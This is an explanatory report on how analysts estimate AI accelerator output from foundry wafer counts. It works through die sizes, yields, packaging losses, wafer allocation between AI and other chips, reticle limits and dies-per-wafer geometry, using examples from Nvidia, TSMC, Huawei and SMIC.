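# From wafer counts to working AI chips: die size, yield, binning and the uncertainty of production estimates

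## Why AI chips are counted from wafers, and the steps in between

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. Manufacturers print many copies of a circuit on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, then cut the wafer into pieces, discard the pieces that fail and assemble the rest into finished devices. Anyone who knows how many wafers a factory completed, and roughly what happened at each later step, can therefore estimate how many accelerators those wafers produced.

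Governments and researchers want to know the number of accelerators because it informs decisions they are already making. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, an Under Secretary at the US Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). In August the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) proposed export limits on AI chips based on a yearly intelligence assessment of China's own chip capability and capacity. In December the US government approved sales to China of the H200, an Nvidia chip more capable than any that Chinese firms could make. Press reports linked the approval to estimates that Huawei's capacity for its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, would reach "a few million" in 2026. The committee objected in a letter to the Secretary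 of Commerce (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Its chairman, John Moolenaar, thought it far from clear that China could make the 910C at scale, or at all, and asked to see the evidence and analysis behind the decision.

Total computing power depends on both the number of chips and the performance of each. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the two and conclude that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Any error in the chip count causes a proportional error in the result, and makers seldom publish the count. Even listed American companies report revenue for whole business segments, so outsiders have to estimate how much came from each product. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a dataset on the supply chain, lists this difficulty among its main sources of error. An inspector checking compliance with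 a future treaty on AI hardware might face a maker with even less reason to disclose its production.

Analysts can estimate wafer production from public accounts more directly than they can estimate the number of finished accelerators. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, reports its wafer revenue each quarter for each generation of its technology. Epoch AI divides that revenue by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, revenue from the 3-nanometre generation was $8.01 billion, or about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. Epoch AI's price range of $17,000 to $22,000 gives between 364,000 and 471,000 wafers, and the analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 385,000.

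### How a wafer becomes an accelerator

Most companies that design AI chips don't own chip factories, so they hire a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names TSMC and Samsung as foundries that produce its wafers, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as its memory suppliers, and contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron for assembly, testing and packaging. The information needed to estimate chip production is therefore split among several companies, each with its own reasons not to disclose it.

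Engineers design each chip for one process node, meaning one generation of manufacturing technology at one foundry. Nodes have names such as 7 nm or 3 nm. The names no longer correspond to any particular measurement on the chip, but a smaller number still broadly means that more transistors fit into the same area. A design cannot simply move to another node, so wafers from an older production line can't be counted toward a chip designed for a newer one.

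Advanced factories use wafers 300 mm across. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, describes how a factory lays down a layer of material, coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, and etches away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. The factory repeats this over many layers, first to form the transistors and then to wire them together, which takes hundreds of steps and typically about three months. Machines process the wafer as a whole throughout, so a factory's output is naturally counted in wafers rather than chips. The factory scraps wafers that go wrong along the way, so it always completes fewer than it starts.

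A completed wafer carries a grid of identical rectangular dies, each a single copy of the circuit. A tester presses fine probes against each die to find out whether it works and how well, and a saw or laser then cuts the dies apart, a step known as dicing. AI dies are unusually large, up to roughly 850 square millimetres according to Epoch AI, and few of that size fit on a wafer.

To work as an accelerator, a bare die needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory dies, very close by. In packaging, the manufacturer mounts the compute die and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense wiring that carries data between them. TSMC calls its version CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate). Nvidia's H100 has one compute die with six memory stacks around it, while the later Blackwell design joins two large compute dies with eight stacks. Packaging also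 causes losses, because when a package fails, the manufacturer usually scraps the good dies and memory inside it too.

### The conversion

Put in order, these steps give a single formula:

> accelerators = completed wafers × share used for AI dies × die sites per wafer × sellable yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per accelerator

The table defines each factor and gives it a value for a first worked example. The values are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic and don't describe a real factory.

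| Factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completed wafers | Wafers that leave the production line | 10,000 |
| Share used for AI dies | Fraction of those wafers that carry accelerator circuits | 100% |
| Die sites per wafer | Whole dies that fit on one wafer, before any testing | 60 |
| Sellable yield | Share of die sites that end up in a product, including flawed dies with the damaged part switched off | 60% |
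| Packaging yield | Share of assembled packages that work | 95% |
| Dies per accelerator | Compute dies in each finished device | 2 |

Ten thousand wafers with 60 sites each give 600,000 die sites. At a sellable yield of 60 per cent, 360,000 dies go on to packaging. Each package holds two dies, which makes 180,000 packages, and 95 per cent of those work, leaving 171,000 accelerators.

Now suppose that only the sellable yield changes. Epoch AI takes 50 to 85 per cent as the typical range for the share of dies that pass testing at advanced nodes, with larger dies towards the bottom. At 50 per cent the same 10,000 wafers give 142,500 accelerators, and at 85 per cent they give 242,250. Yields can also be much lower. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report that only about 20 per cent of the largest dies of Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, met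 their target. A sellable yield of 20 per cent would reduce the example to 57,000 accelerators. Tom's Hardware adds that Cambricon might sell some of the failures as lesser products, in which case its sellable yield is higher than 20 per cent. Press reports of "yield" often don't specify whether they mean the share of dies that meet the target or the share that can be sold. Across these cases, the highest estimate from the same number of wafers is more than four times the lowest.

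The formula also runs backwards. Someone who knows how many accelerators a company sold can work out how many wafers it must have used, and this is how Epoch AI estimates the share of the world's advanced wafers that goes to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Its version reads:

> logic wafers = units ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

"Logic" here means the compute dies, not the memory. The formula has no separate term for the number of dies in each accelerator because Epoch AI already includes it in the dies per wafer. In the example above, the 171,000 accelerators sold would have required 10,000 wafers at a yield of 60 per cent, 30,000 at 20 per cent and only about 7,100 at 85 per cent. Underestimating yield therefore makes the chip count too low when it is calculated from wafers, and the wafer count too high when it is calculated from chips.

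Working backwards from chip sales to wafers requires adjusting for the delay between production and sale and for unsold stock. Epoch AI assumes that a wafer leaves the foundry about ten weeks before the finished accelerator reaches a buyer, so it assigns most of the wafers behind one quarter's sales to the previous quarter. It also adds back unsold chips, since they used wafers too. It estimates that about 600,000 to 700,000 of Nvidia's H20 chips were left over when the US restricted their export in April 2025.

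An estimator who has both a wafer count and a sales count can also use the formula to solve for the yield, which is often the number the industry guards most closely. Any errors in the two counts carry over into the yield estimate.

### What an outsider can measure and what the maker keeps secret

Two of the factors are physical, and anyone with a finished accelerator can open it to count the compute dies and measure their size, which, with the size of the wafer, determines the number of die sites. Estimators do not always have a chip to measure, and Epoch AI relies on public specifications, analysts' reports and press coverage for many of its die sizes, but the uncertainty in these two factors is small compared with that in the others. Both stay the same while a design is in production but can change sharply when a new design replaces it. Epoch AI puts the Ascend 910C at two dies of about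 665 square millimetres each and its successor, the Ascend 950, at two of about 400, so an estimator who used the old die size for the new chip would undercount badly.

Geometry alone is enough to test some published claims. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's leading foundry, would need no more than 20,000 wafers a month to make "millions" of Ascend dies a month. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, enough for at most 106 of the 665-square-millimetre dies if none were lost at the round edge. 20,000 wafers could therefore hold at most 2.1 million of these dies, or 3.5 million of the smaller 400-square-millimetre dies. After edge losses and defects, making millions a month looks unachievable for the larger die and difficult for the smaller one. Millions a year would be well within these limits. It would also be more consistent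 with the article's other estimate, that SMIC's entire advanced capacity, 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, could produce tens of millions of dies a year.

Yield depends on how many flaws the factory leaves on each wafer and how well the design tolerates them. Neither is visible in a finished chip, because the chips that fail never leave the factory. AMD, which designs accelerators that TSMC makes, told investors in its February 2026 annual filing that yields result from both product design and process and packaging technology that is typically proprietary to the manufacturer. The filing also lists limited control over yield among the risks of relying on outside factories. Yield also changes from month to month as the factory improves its process, so even a leaked figure goes out of date.

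Packaging yield is just as secret but adds less uncertainty to an estimate. Epoch AI uses 95 to 99 per cent for the mature form of CoWoS, and across that range the result in the worked example changes only from 171,000 to 178,200. Yields for newer and more complicated packages started lower.

The share of wafers used for AI dies can introduce a larger error than any plausible guess about yield, because that share can be very low. It was 100 per cent in the worked example, but it is much lower at a foundry that also makes phone and laptop processors. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers of accelerators used only about 10 per cent of TSMC's advanced wafer capacity in 2025. Counting all of that capacity as AI wafers would produce an estimate roughly ten times too high. Foundries do not publish how they divide their wafers among customers' products, so an estimator has to infer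 it.

The formula also implicitly assumes that there is enough memory and packaging capacity for every good die. Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory, not wafers, the main limit on Huawei's production in 2026. When memory is the limit, working dies can pile up in storage, and a wafer count gives the number of accelerators the maker could have finished if memory had not run short, which may be well above the number it did finish.

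## Which wafers carried AI chips

TSMC shipped 15.0 million wafers in 2025, up from 12.9 million in 2024, according to TSMC's *2026 AGM Minutes* (2026). These totals are in "12-inch equivalents", so smaller wafers from TSMC's older factories count as fractions of a 300 mm wafer, in proportion to their area. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, about 3.4 million of the 2025 wafers belonged to the 3 nm and 5 nm generations, which the leading AI accelerators use, and the four largest American accelerator designers needed fewer than 400,000. An estimator therefore has to establish how many wafers left the relevant production lines and how many of those carried AI dies.

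### Capacity, starts and completed wafers

A published wafer count may refer to installed capacity (the number of wafers a factory could process in a month), wafer starts (the number that entered the line) or completed wafers (the number that came out). The conversion formula requires completed wafers, but press reports often don't make clear which of the three they give.

Capacity and starts differ because factories don't always run full. According to TSMC's annual report, its factories could process more than 17 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers in 2025. It shipped 15.0 million, which suggests an average utilisation of at most 88 per cent. That average is misleading for AI chips. Chen and Chen report in *TSMC 3Q25 earnings hit a record high with gross margin near 60%* that the 5 nm and 3 nm lines ran at full capacity in the third quarter, so the slack was in older technology. Factories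 can also exceed their official capacity. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, expect TSMC's 3 nm lines to do so in the second half of 2026, as the company pushes its machines harder and moves some processing steps to other factories.

Factories complete fewer wafers than they start because some are scrapped. A machine fault or a misaligned layer can ruin a whole wafer or batch, and these losses are in addition to the individual dies that later fail testing. A factory that starts 100,000 wafers and scraps 5 per cent completes 95,000. The 5 per cent is illustrative, since foundries rarely publish their ordinary scrap rates. Figures for accidents are sometimes public. TechSoda's *TSMC's 2024 Annual Report* gives net insurance claims of about NT$8.3 billion for two earthquakes, in April 2024 and January 2025, equal to about 0.2 per cent of TSMC's 2025 revenue. The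 claims may include damaged equipment and may not match the full loss. An estimator also has to check whether a quoted yield already allows for scrapped wafers, to avoid subtracting the same loss twice.

An accelerator sold on December 31 started as a blank wafer in late July, assuming three months in the factory and the ten weeks that Epoch AI allows between completed wafer and sale (its range is 8 to 14 weeks).

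The delay hardly matters when production is constant, but matters a great deal during an expansion. Suppose a line that always runs full and scraps nothing has been running at 10,000 wafers a month, then grows steadily to 20,000 over one year.

| What the estimator counts | Wafers |
|---|---|
| Capacity at the end of the year, times 12 | 240,000 |
| Wafers started during the year | 180,000 |
| Wafers completed during the year | 154,000 |
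| Wafers behind the accelerators sold during the year | 139,000 |

Year-end capacity overstates the number of wafers used for the year's sales by 73 per cent, even though every number in the table is correct for what it measures.

Real expansions have been almost as steep. TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity grew from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, according to the industry reports Epoch AI uses. Multiplying the midpoint of the end-of-2025 range by 12 would give 840,000 packaging wafers for 2025. Epoch AI instead draws a straight line between the two year-end midpoints and adds up the months, which gives about 645,000.

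TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Up to 15% 3nm Price Hike in 2H26* (2026) relays a newspaper report that monthly 3 nm capacity rose from around 130,000 wafers in early 2026 to between 160,000 and 175,000 in the second quarter. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) gives the same second-quarter range, also from unnamed industry sources, so it may not be independent confirmation. Multiplying these figures by 12 gives between 1.56 million and 2.1 million wafers a year, depending on which month the estimator uses.

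### Counting wafers from revenue

Dividing TSMC's revenue from a node by an assumed wafer price avoids several of these problems, because customers pay for wafers that TSMC has completed and shipped.

TSMC's quarterly results give each node's share as a percentage of wafer revenue, which is smaller than total revenue because TSMC also sells packaging and other services. TSMC (2026) reported total revenue of $33.73 billion for the last quarter of 2025, with 3 nm at 28 per cent of wafer revenue. Taking 28 per cent of total revenue gives $9.44 billion, or 472,000 wafers at $20,000 each. Epoch AI uses a 3 nm revenue of $8.01 billion, which gives 400,000 wafers at the same price.

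TSMC publishes revenue shares as whole percentages, which adds a rounding error. The error hardly affects a node with a share of 28 per cent, but it matters for a new node with a small share. TSMC (2026) reported that its 2 nm generation made up 3 per cent of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The true share could have been from 2.5 to 3.5 per cent, so rounding alone makes the wafer count uncertain by about 17 per cent in either direction.

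The price per wafer is the weakest input, because TSMC negotiates it privately with each customer. Epoch AI uses these values:

| Node | Median price | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 nm | $20,000 | $17,000 to $22,000 |
| 4 nm | $18,500 | $16,000 to $20,000 |
| 5 nm | $17,500 | $16,000 to $19,000 |

The 4 nm process is a variant of 5 nm, and its wafers fall within TSMC's 5 nm revenue.

Epoch AI checks its 3 nm wafer counts against those of SemiAnalysis. The last column below shows the average wafer price implied by dividing TSMC's revenue by the SemiAnalysis count.

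| Quarter of 2025 | 3 nm revenue | Epoch AI's count | SemiAnalysis's count | Price that would reconcile them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.87 billion | 244,000 | 215,000 | $22,700 |
| Second | $6.03 billion | 302,000 | 285,000 | $21,200 |
| Third | $6.64 billion | 332,000 | 300,000 | $22,100 |
| Fourth | $8.01 billion | 400,000 | 385,000 | $20,800 |
| Whole year | $25.55 billion | 1,278,000 | 1,185,000 | $21,600 |

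Epoch AI's count is higher in every quarter, by between 4 and 13 per cent. Epoch AI suggests that its fixed price of $20,000 per wafer may be the reason. TSMC sells several variants of its 3 nm process to customers with different contracts, so the average price probably changes from quarter to quarter, and whenever it is above $20,000 the method counts too many wafers. This is plausible, but some of the gap may come from other parts of the two models. The price that would make the two counts match is above Epoch AI's own upper limit in two of the four quarters, and it falls, rises and falls again within a year.

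Still, a disagreement of 8 per cent over the year is small for estimates of this kind, and the reported capacity supports both counts. Epoch AI's fourth-quarter figure equals 133,000 wafers a month and SemiAnalysis's 128,000, close to the 130,000 a month that TrendForce relays for early 2026. The table also shows that annualising a year-end rate overstates the number of wafers completed in the year. Four times Epoch AI's fourth-quarter figure is 1.6 million, 25 per cent more than its estimate of TSMC's shipments for the whole year.

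The method will get harder to use if prices change quickly. TrendForce reports that TSMC was expected to raise 3 nm prices by up to 15 per cent in the second half of 2026 and by another 5 to 10 per cent in 2027. If the average price rose from $20,000 to $23,000, an estimator still using $20,000 would count 100,000 wafers as 115,000. Revenue and wafer shipments can also move in opposite directions. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) shows total shipments falling by 3 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, to 3.96 million wafers, while revenue in dollars rose by 1.9 per cent. The share of wafer revenue from expensive 3 nm wafers rose from 23 to 28 per cent.

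### Dividing the wafers between AI and other chips

Most of the 3 nm wafers in that table went to products other than AI accelerators. Nvidia's main accelerators in 2025, the Hopper and Blackwell generations, used variants of the 5 nm family, as did Google's TPU v6 and Amazon's Trainium2, according to Epoch AI. Only a few accelerators, such as AMD's MI350 and Google's TPU v7, used 3 nm. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four accelerator designers combined.

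Epoch AI's figures imply a world supply of about 3.8 million wafers across both generations in 2025, allowing for the small share made by other foundries. It estimates that the four designers used about 10 per cent of these, or about 380,000 wafers. Each percentage point represents 38,000 wafers, which would yield about 650,000 accelerators at the rate in the first worked example, where 10,000 wafers became 171,000 accelerators.

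Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts the share of wafers used for AI chips at about 11 per cent, while another Epoch AI analysis puts it at about 12 per cent for 2025. Raising the share from 10 to 12 per cent means a fifth more AI wafers from the same total.

Much of the difference seems to come from the assumed delay. The analysis that arrives at 12 per cent uses a delay of 16 weeks between making the dies and selling the accelerators, compared with 10 weeks in the detailed methodology and 12 in Epoch AI's list of frequently asked questions. With a 16-week delay, the accelerators sold in 2025 came from wafers made between about September 2024 and August 2025. TSMC was making fewer wafers then, so the total for comparison falls from 3.8 million to between 3.2 and 3.5 million. The same 380,000 wafers would be about 11 per cent of that total.

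This problem would not arise at a factory that made only AI dies, because the share would be 100 per cent. TSMC's 3 nm lines are moving in that direction. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60 per cent of 3 nm output in 2026, as Nvidia's new Rubin generation and Amazon's Trainium3 join Google's TPUs there, and 86 per cent in 2027. An error of two percentage points in the share changes the estimated number of AI wafers by 20 per cent when the true share is 10 per cent, but by about 3 per cent when it is 60 per cent and about 2 per cent when it is 86 per cent. SMIC makes phone processors as well as Ascend dies for Huawei, so the split between AI and other wafers matters as much there as it did at TSMC in 2025.

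Even for a line that mostly makes AI chips, the AI share depends on which chips are counted. The 60 and 86 per cent figures include the ordinary processors that run alongside accelerators and the networking chips that connect them, whereas Epoch AI's 10 per cent covers accelerators alone. The number of accelerators per wafer also varies by model. The estimates by Chiam and colleagues imply that one 3 nm wafer yields about six Rubins or fourteen TPU v7s.

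### Evidence about who used the wafers

Customer revenue is the most direct public evidence on allocation. TSMC's annual report lists, without naming them, all customers that provide at least 10 per cent of revenue. "Customer A's" share rose from 12 per cent in 2024 to 19 per cent in 2025, while "Customer B's" fell from 22 to 17 per cent. According to a Taiwan News article that user nl (2026) reposted on an industry forum, reporters identified Customer A as Nvidia because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already said that the company was now TSMC's largest customer. Asia Business Daily's *Driven by Surging Demand for AI GPUs* (2026) makes the same identification and names Apple as the company that Nvidia overtook.

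Converting those payments into wafer counts is much less certain. Customer A paid TSMC about $23.2 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia's accelerators used about 280,000 logic wafers, worth roughly $5 billion, and 377,000 packaging wafers, worth between $4.5 billion and $6.4 billion. Together these wafers account for at most half of the payments. Nvidia's gaming, networking and general-purpose processors presumably account for much of the rest, but public figures don't show how much.

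TSMC's management told investors that AI accelerators brought in a "high-teens" percentage of total revenue in 2025, according to the call transcript on SemiWiki. If that means 17 to 19 per cent, that is $21 billion to $23 billion. Subtracting the $8.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates the four designers spent on CoWoS leaves enough for roughly 600,000 to 750,000 wafers at $20,000 each, far more than 380,000. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* cites a projection of 688,000 wafers for all AI processors, which is in the same range.

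Part of the gap must come from AI chip designers outside the four, and some accelerator revenue may pay for testing, masks and other services. It's unclear whether these explain the whole gap. If they don't, the true share of advanced wafers used for AI chips could be 15 per cent or more, and an estimate based on 10 per cent would then miss at least a third of the AI wafers.

TSMC's revenue by type of product is less helpful. High-performance computing provided 58 per cent of revenue in 2025, up from 51 per cent a year earlier, while smartphones fell from 35 to 29 per cent, according to Manufacturing Dive. TSMC says the computing category also includes PCs, tablets, game consoles and base stations. Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage* says it covers Apple's Mac processors too, so the category doesn't separate Nvidia from Apple. The shift is consistent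 with a growing share for AI, but the computing figure is only a loose upper limit on that share.

Another approach is to estimate the wafers that went into other products and subtract them from the total. An analyst can multiply the number of phones sold by the area of silicon in each, allow for yield, and do the same for PCs and tablets. Counterpoint Research's *Foundry Wafer Demand Forecast by Application, Q3 2025* (2025) collects the necessary inputs, including device shipments, chip vendors' market shares and wafer shipments by node.

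Subtraction works badly when AI's share is small. Suppose other products used 90 per cent of the wafers and the analyst's estimate of them is off by 5 per cent. The remainder comes out as either 5.5 or 14.5 per cent, when it should be 10. Analysts can also easily leave products out. The iPhone's share of Apple's wafers has fallen from 74 to 57 per cent as the company designed more of its own chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Apple-TSMC*, so an estimate based only on iPhone sales now misses over two-fifths of Apple's use. Subtraction counts whatever the analyst misses, along with unused capacity, as AI production.

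In a teardown, engineers open a finished product and examine its dies. They can identify the process used to make a die and measure its size, which narrows down the production lines whose wafers could have carried it. For example, a Blackwell die can't have come from a 3 nm wafer. A teardown of one device doesn't show how many others the factory made, so analysts have to combine it with sales figures.

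All this evidence goes out of date quickly because a foundry can reassign production without building anything. Epoch AI notes that in 2024 and 2025 accelerator designers could increase their share of advanced wafers by outbidding other customers. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues expected phone makers to start 437,000 wafers at 3 nm during the year, but saw signs that phone sales would fall as memory became more expensive. They calculated that moving 5 per cent of those wafers to AI would allow about 100,000 more Rubins or 300,000 more TPU v7s. Moving 25 per cent would allow about 700,000 Rubins or 1.5 million TPUs, provided there was enough memory and packaging.

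Such a switch affects only new wafers, since a factory can't turn a half-finished phone wafer into an accelerator wafer. With three months of processing and ten weeks from completed wafer to sale, the extra accelerators would reach buyers about five months after the decision. Until then, an estimate based on current sales would still reflect the old allocation.

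## Die size and the number of dies that fit on a wafer

A 300 mm wafer has room for about 80 dies of the size used in Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator, or about 460 of the size used in its Kirin 9020 phone processor, based on Epoch AI's die areas. So once an estimator knows how many wafers carried AI dies, they need to find out how large those dies were.

### The reticle limit

Factories print circuits on a wafer one area at a time. As SemiAnalysis explains, a lithography machine moves the wafer under a slit of light until it has transferred the whole pattern from a mask, also called a photomask or reticle. Then it steps to a fresh area and repeats the scan. The area that one full exposure covers is called the exposure field.

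The optics of standard lithography machines shrink the mask's pattern fourfold in each direction, so a patterned area of 104 by 132 mm on the mask becomes a field of 26 by 33 mm on the wafer (slides by van Schoot, Troost and colleagues, 2017, *High-NA EUV lithography enabling Moore’s law in the next decade*). An ordinary die can't be larger than this field, which covers 858 square millimetres. In practice it has to be slightly smaller, because the field also has to hold the narrow lanes along which the wafer will be cut.

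Published figures for the limit vary. A magazine article on Readly (2024) gives 858 square millimetres and treats anything above 800 as effectively at the limit. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with NVIDIA GPU-Based Systems* (Kundu, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) gives about 815 in one place and about 800 in another. Both of these figures are too low, since the die in Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, measured 826 square millimetres.

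AI chip designers make dies close to the maximum size because a larger die holds more arithmetic units, and units on the same die can exchange data faster and with less energy than units on separate chips. The main drawback is that a larger die is more likely to contain a flaw.

The limit on die size will fall as factories adopt High NA lithography machines, made by the Dutch company ASML. NA stands for numerical aperture, and a higher one means the optics gather a wider cone of light. ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE* page says the first model prints features 1.7 times smaller than the previous generation could in one exposure. The wider cone also strikes the mask at steeper angles, where the mask reflects less light. ASML and its optics partner Zeiss reduced the angles by shrinking the pattern eightfold instead of fourfold in one direction. Because the masks stay the same size, this halves the area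 one exposure can print, to 26 by 16.5 mm, or 429 square millimetres.

To print an 800-square-millimetre die on a High NA machine, a factory would have to stitch two exposures together. The Next Web's *TSMC backs ASML’s plan for bigger masks* notes that stitching slows production and creates a seam where defects are more likely. The alternative is to arrange the chip to fit the machine's smaller field. According to ASML, Intel offers customers both options and uses High NA for only some layers of its 18A process.

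Larger masks would restore the full field. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, called them "a no-brainer" in 2024 (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks*). In September 2026, ASML and TSMC announced a plan to have a pilot line by 2031 and be ready for production by 2033 (ASML, 2026). TSMC intends to start using High NA in volume in 2030 with today's masks, so its designers may have to choose between smaller dies and stitching until about 2033. SMIC isn't affected because its older machines have the full 26 by 33 mm field.

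### How large the dies in current accelerators are

Chip designers disclose some die areas, and others have to be measured or guessed. Nvidia published the H100's area, 814 square millimetres, in a technical whitepaper, as TechPowerUp reported. Nvidia didn't give a figure for Blackwell at launch. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, later removed a Blackwell accelerator from a server. The summary of its *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* describes two dies of nearly the maximum size, and another TechInsights page describes the die area as nearly double that of Hopper, the H100's generation. Both descriptions fit the total of about 1,600 square millimetres that Kundu and colleagues use, or 800 for each die.

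| Accelerator | Compute dies | Area of each die (square mm) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 1 | 826 | Press report |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 814 | Disclosed by Nvidia |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2 | About 800 | Estimate, consistent with a teardown |
| Google's largest TPUs | Varies by model | About 800 | Press report, no model named |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2 | About 665 | Epoch AI, basis not stated |
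| Huawei Ascend 950 | 2 | About 400 | Epoch AI, basis not stated |

The Ascend 910C figure is probably more reliable than the 950 figure. Engineers have taken a 910C apart and traced its compute dies to TSMC, so they had the chance to measure them. For the 950, the physical evidence Epoch AI mentions is a purported photograph.

### From die area to die sites

The usual approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is:

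> sites = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The wafer's area is πd²/4, so dividing it by S gives the number of dies that would fit if none were lost at the edge. For the H100, this is 70,686 ÷ 814, or 86.8.

Subtracting πd/√(2S) allows for the dies that the wafer's round edge would cut through. A square die of area S has sides of length √S and a diagonal of √(2S), so its corners lie half a diagonal from its centre. Any die whose centre is at least that far inside the wafer's edge will fit, whichever way its corners point. The formula therefore excludes a ring half a diagonal wide just inside the edge. The area of the ring is roughly its circumference times its width, or πd × √(2S)/2, and dividing by S gives πd/√(2S). For the H100, the ring is 20 mm wide and removes 23.4 dies, leaving 63.5, which rounds down to 63 whole dies.

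The ring takes up 27 per cent of the wafer for a die the size of the H100's, but only about 10 per cent for a die of 107 square millimetres, roughly the size of a phone processor. Because larger dies waste more of the wafer, two dies of 400 square millimetres use it better than one of 800. The formula gives 143 sites for the smaller die, enough for 71 pairs, and 64 for the larger, a gain of 11 per cent before any difference in yield. For the same reason, halving the largest printable die from 858 to 429 square millimetres, as High NA does, more than doubles the number of sites, from 59 to 132.

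The formula leaves out several things:

- Factories can't use the outermost rim of the wafer. Epoch AI assumes a loss of 3 mm all round.
- The cutting lanes take up space. Foundries also put test structures in them.
- Real dies are rarely square. The field is only 26 mm wide, so a square die can't exceed 676 square millimetres, and the H100's die must be oblong.
- Dies sit in a straight grid so that a saw can separate them, and the number that fit depends on where the grid lies relative to the wafer's centre.

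### Checking the formula against a drawn layout

Drawing the grid and counting the whole dies shows how much these omissions matter. The layouts below allow for a 3 mm unusable rim and cutting lanes 0.1 mm wide, an illustrative figure. The 814-square-millimetre die measures 26 by 31.3 mm so it fits the exposure field, and the others are square. In each direction, the centre of the wafer can line up with either the middle of a die or a cutting lane, which gives four combinations. The last column gives the lowest and highest counts among them.

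| Die area (square mm) | Wafer area ÷ die area | Formula | Drawn layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 814 | 86 | 63 | 62 to 67 |
| 665 | 106 | 80 | 73 to 82 |
| 400 | 176 | 143 | 137 to 148 |
| 107 | 660 | 596 | 561 to 572 |

The placement that fits the most 814-square-millimetre dies has one die in the centre of the wafer and rows of 3, 7, 9, 9, 11, 9, 9, 7 and 3. A factory normally has good reason to choose the placement that gives the most dies, so the upper figures are the better guide. The formula's results are 2 to 6 per cent below those figures for the three large dies and about 4 per cent above them for the small one.

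The formula gives too low a count for large dies and too high a count for small ones because it makes two opposing errors. It subtracts too many dies at the edge, where some fit if a flat side rather than a corner faces the rim, and it ignores the unusable rim and the cutting lanes. For large dies these errors roughly cancel, and a well-chosen grid adds a few sites. For small dies the formula overstates the edge loss by less, but the rim still takes 4 per cent of the wafer and the lanes add 2 per cent to the space each die needs.

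Replacing 300 mm in the formula with the usable diameter, 294 mm, gives 60 sites for the H100, which is further from the drawn layout than the original answer. The formula already subtracts too many sites at the wafer's edge when dies are large, and the smaller diameter reduces the count further.

### Three figures for the H100

Simple division gives 86 sites for the H100, Kundu and colleagues use 72, and the formula gives 63.

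The figure of 86 is too high because it counts the slivers around the edge as if they could be joined into whole dies. It is still useful as an upper limit, but using it as the actual number of sites would overstate the drawn layout's 67 by 28 per cent.

The figure of 72 also looks too high. Kundu and colleagues don't derive it, although their references include an online calculator for dies per wafer. The formula gives 72 for a die of about 730 square millimetres, but the H100's is 814. Even if the wafer were usable right to its edge and the cutting lanes had no width, it would have only about 70 sites for a die of the H100's area that fits the exposure field. This was true both for a die of 26 by 31.3 mm and for the narrowest possible shape, about 24.7 by 33 mm. The error matters little in the paper, which uses the number to compare how much silicon the H100 and a much larger chip lose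 to defects. It would matter more in a production estimate, where 10,000 wafers would appear to carry 720,000 die sites instead of 670,000.

The formula's estimate of 63 dies per wafer is a little low for the H100. A range of 62 to 67 is reasonable, and the true figure is more likely in the upper half. Nvidia or TSMC could confirm the number by publishing a wafer map, which shows where each die sits.

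### When the number of sites is uncertain

For a chip that someone has opened and measured, this uncertainty is small. For example, *NVIDIA GB202 Blackwell 760mm² GPU die shot revealed* (Rahul S, 2025) reports two areas for Nvidia's GB202, a large gaming processor: 750 square millimetres according to Nvidia and 761 according to a manager at the computer maker ASUS. The formula gives 69 sites for the smaller area and 68 for the larger. Mismeasuring both sides of an H100 die by 0.1 mm would change its count by about half a site. Grid placement matters more than measurement here, as it moves the H100's count by about 4 per cent either side of the middle. By comparison, the 50 to 85 per cent range that Epoch AI gives for typical yields changes the number of working dies by a factor of 1.7.

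The uncertainty is larger for a design that nobody outside the company has examined. An error of 10 per cent in the area changes the number of sites by about 11 or 12 per cent, because larger dies also waste more space at the wafer's edge. If the Ascend 950's dies turned out to be 350 square millimetres instead of 400, a wafer would have 166 sites instead of 143. If they turned out to be 450, it would have 125.

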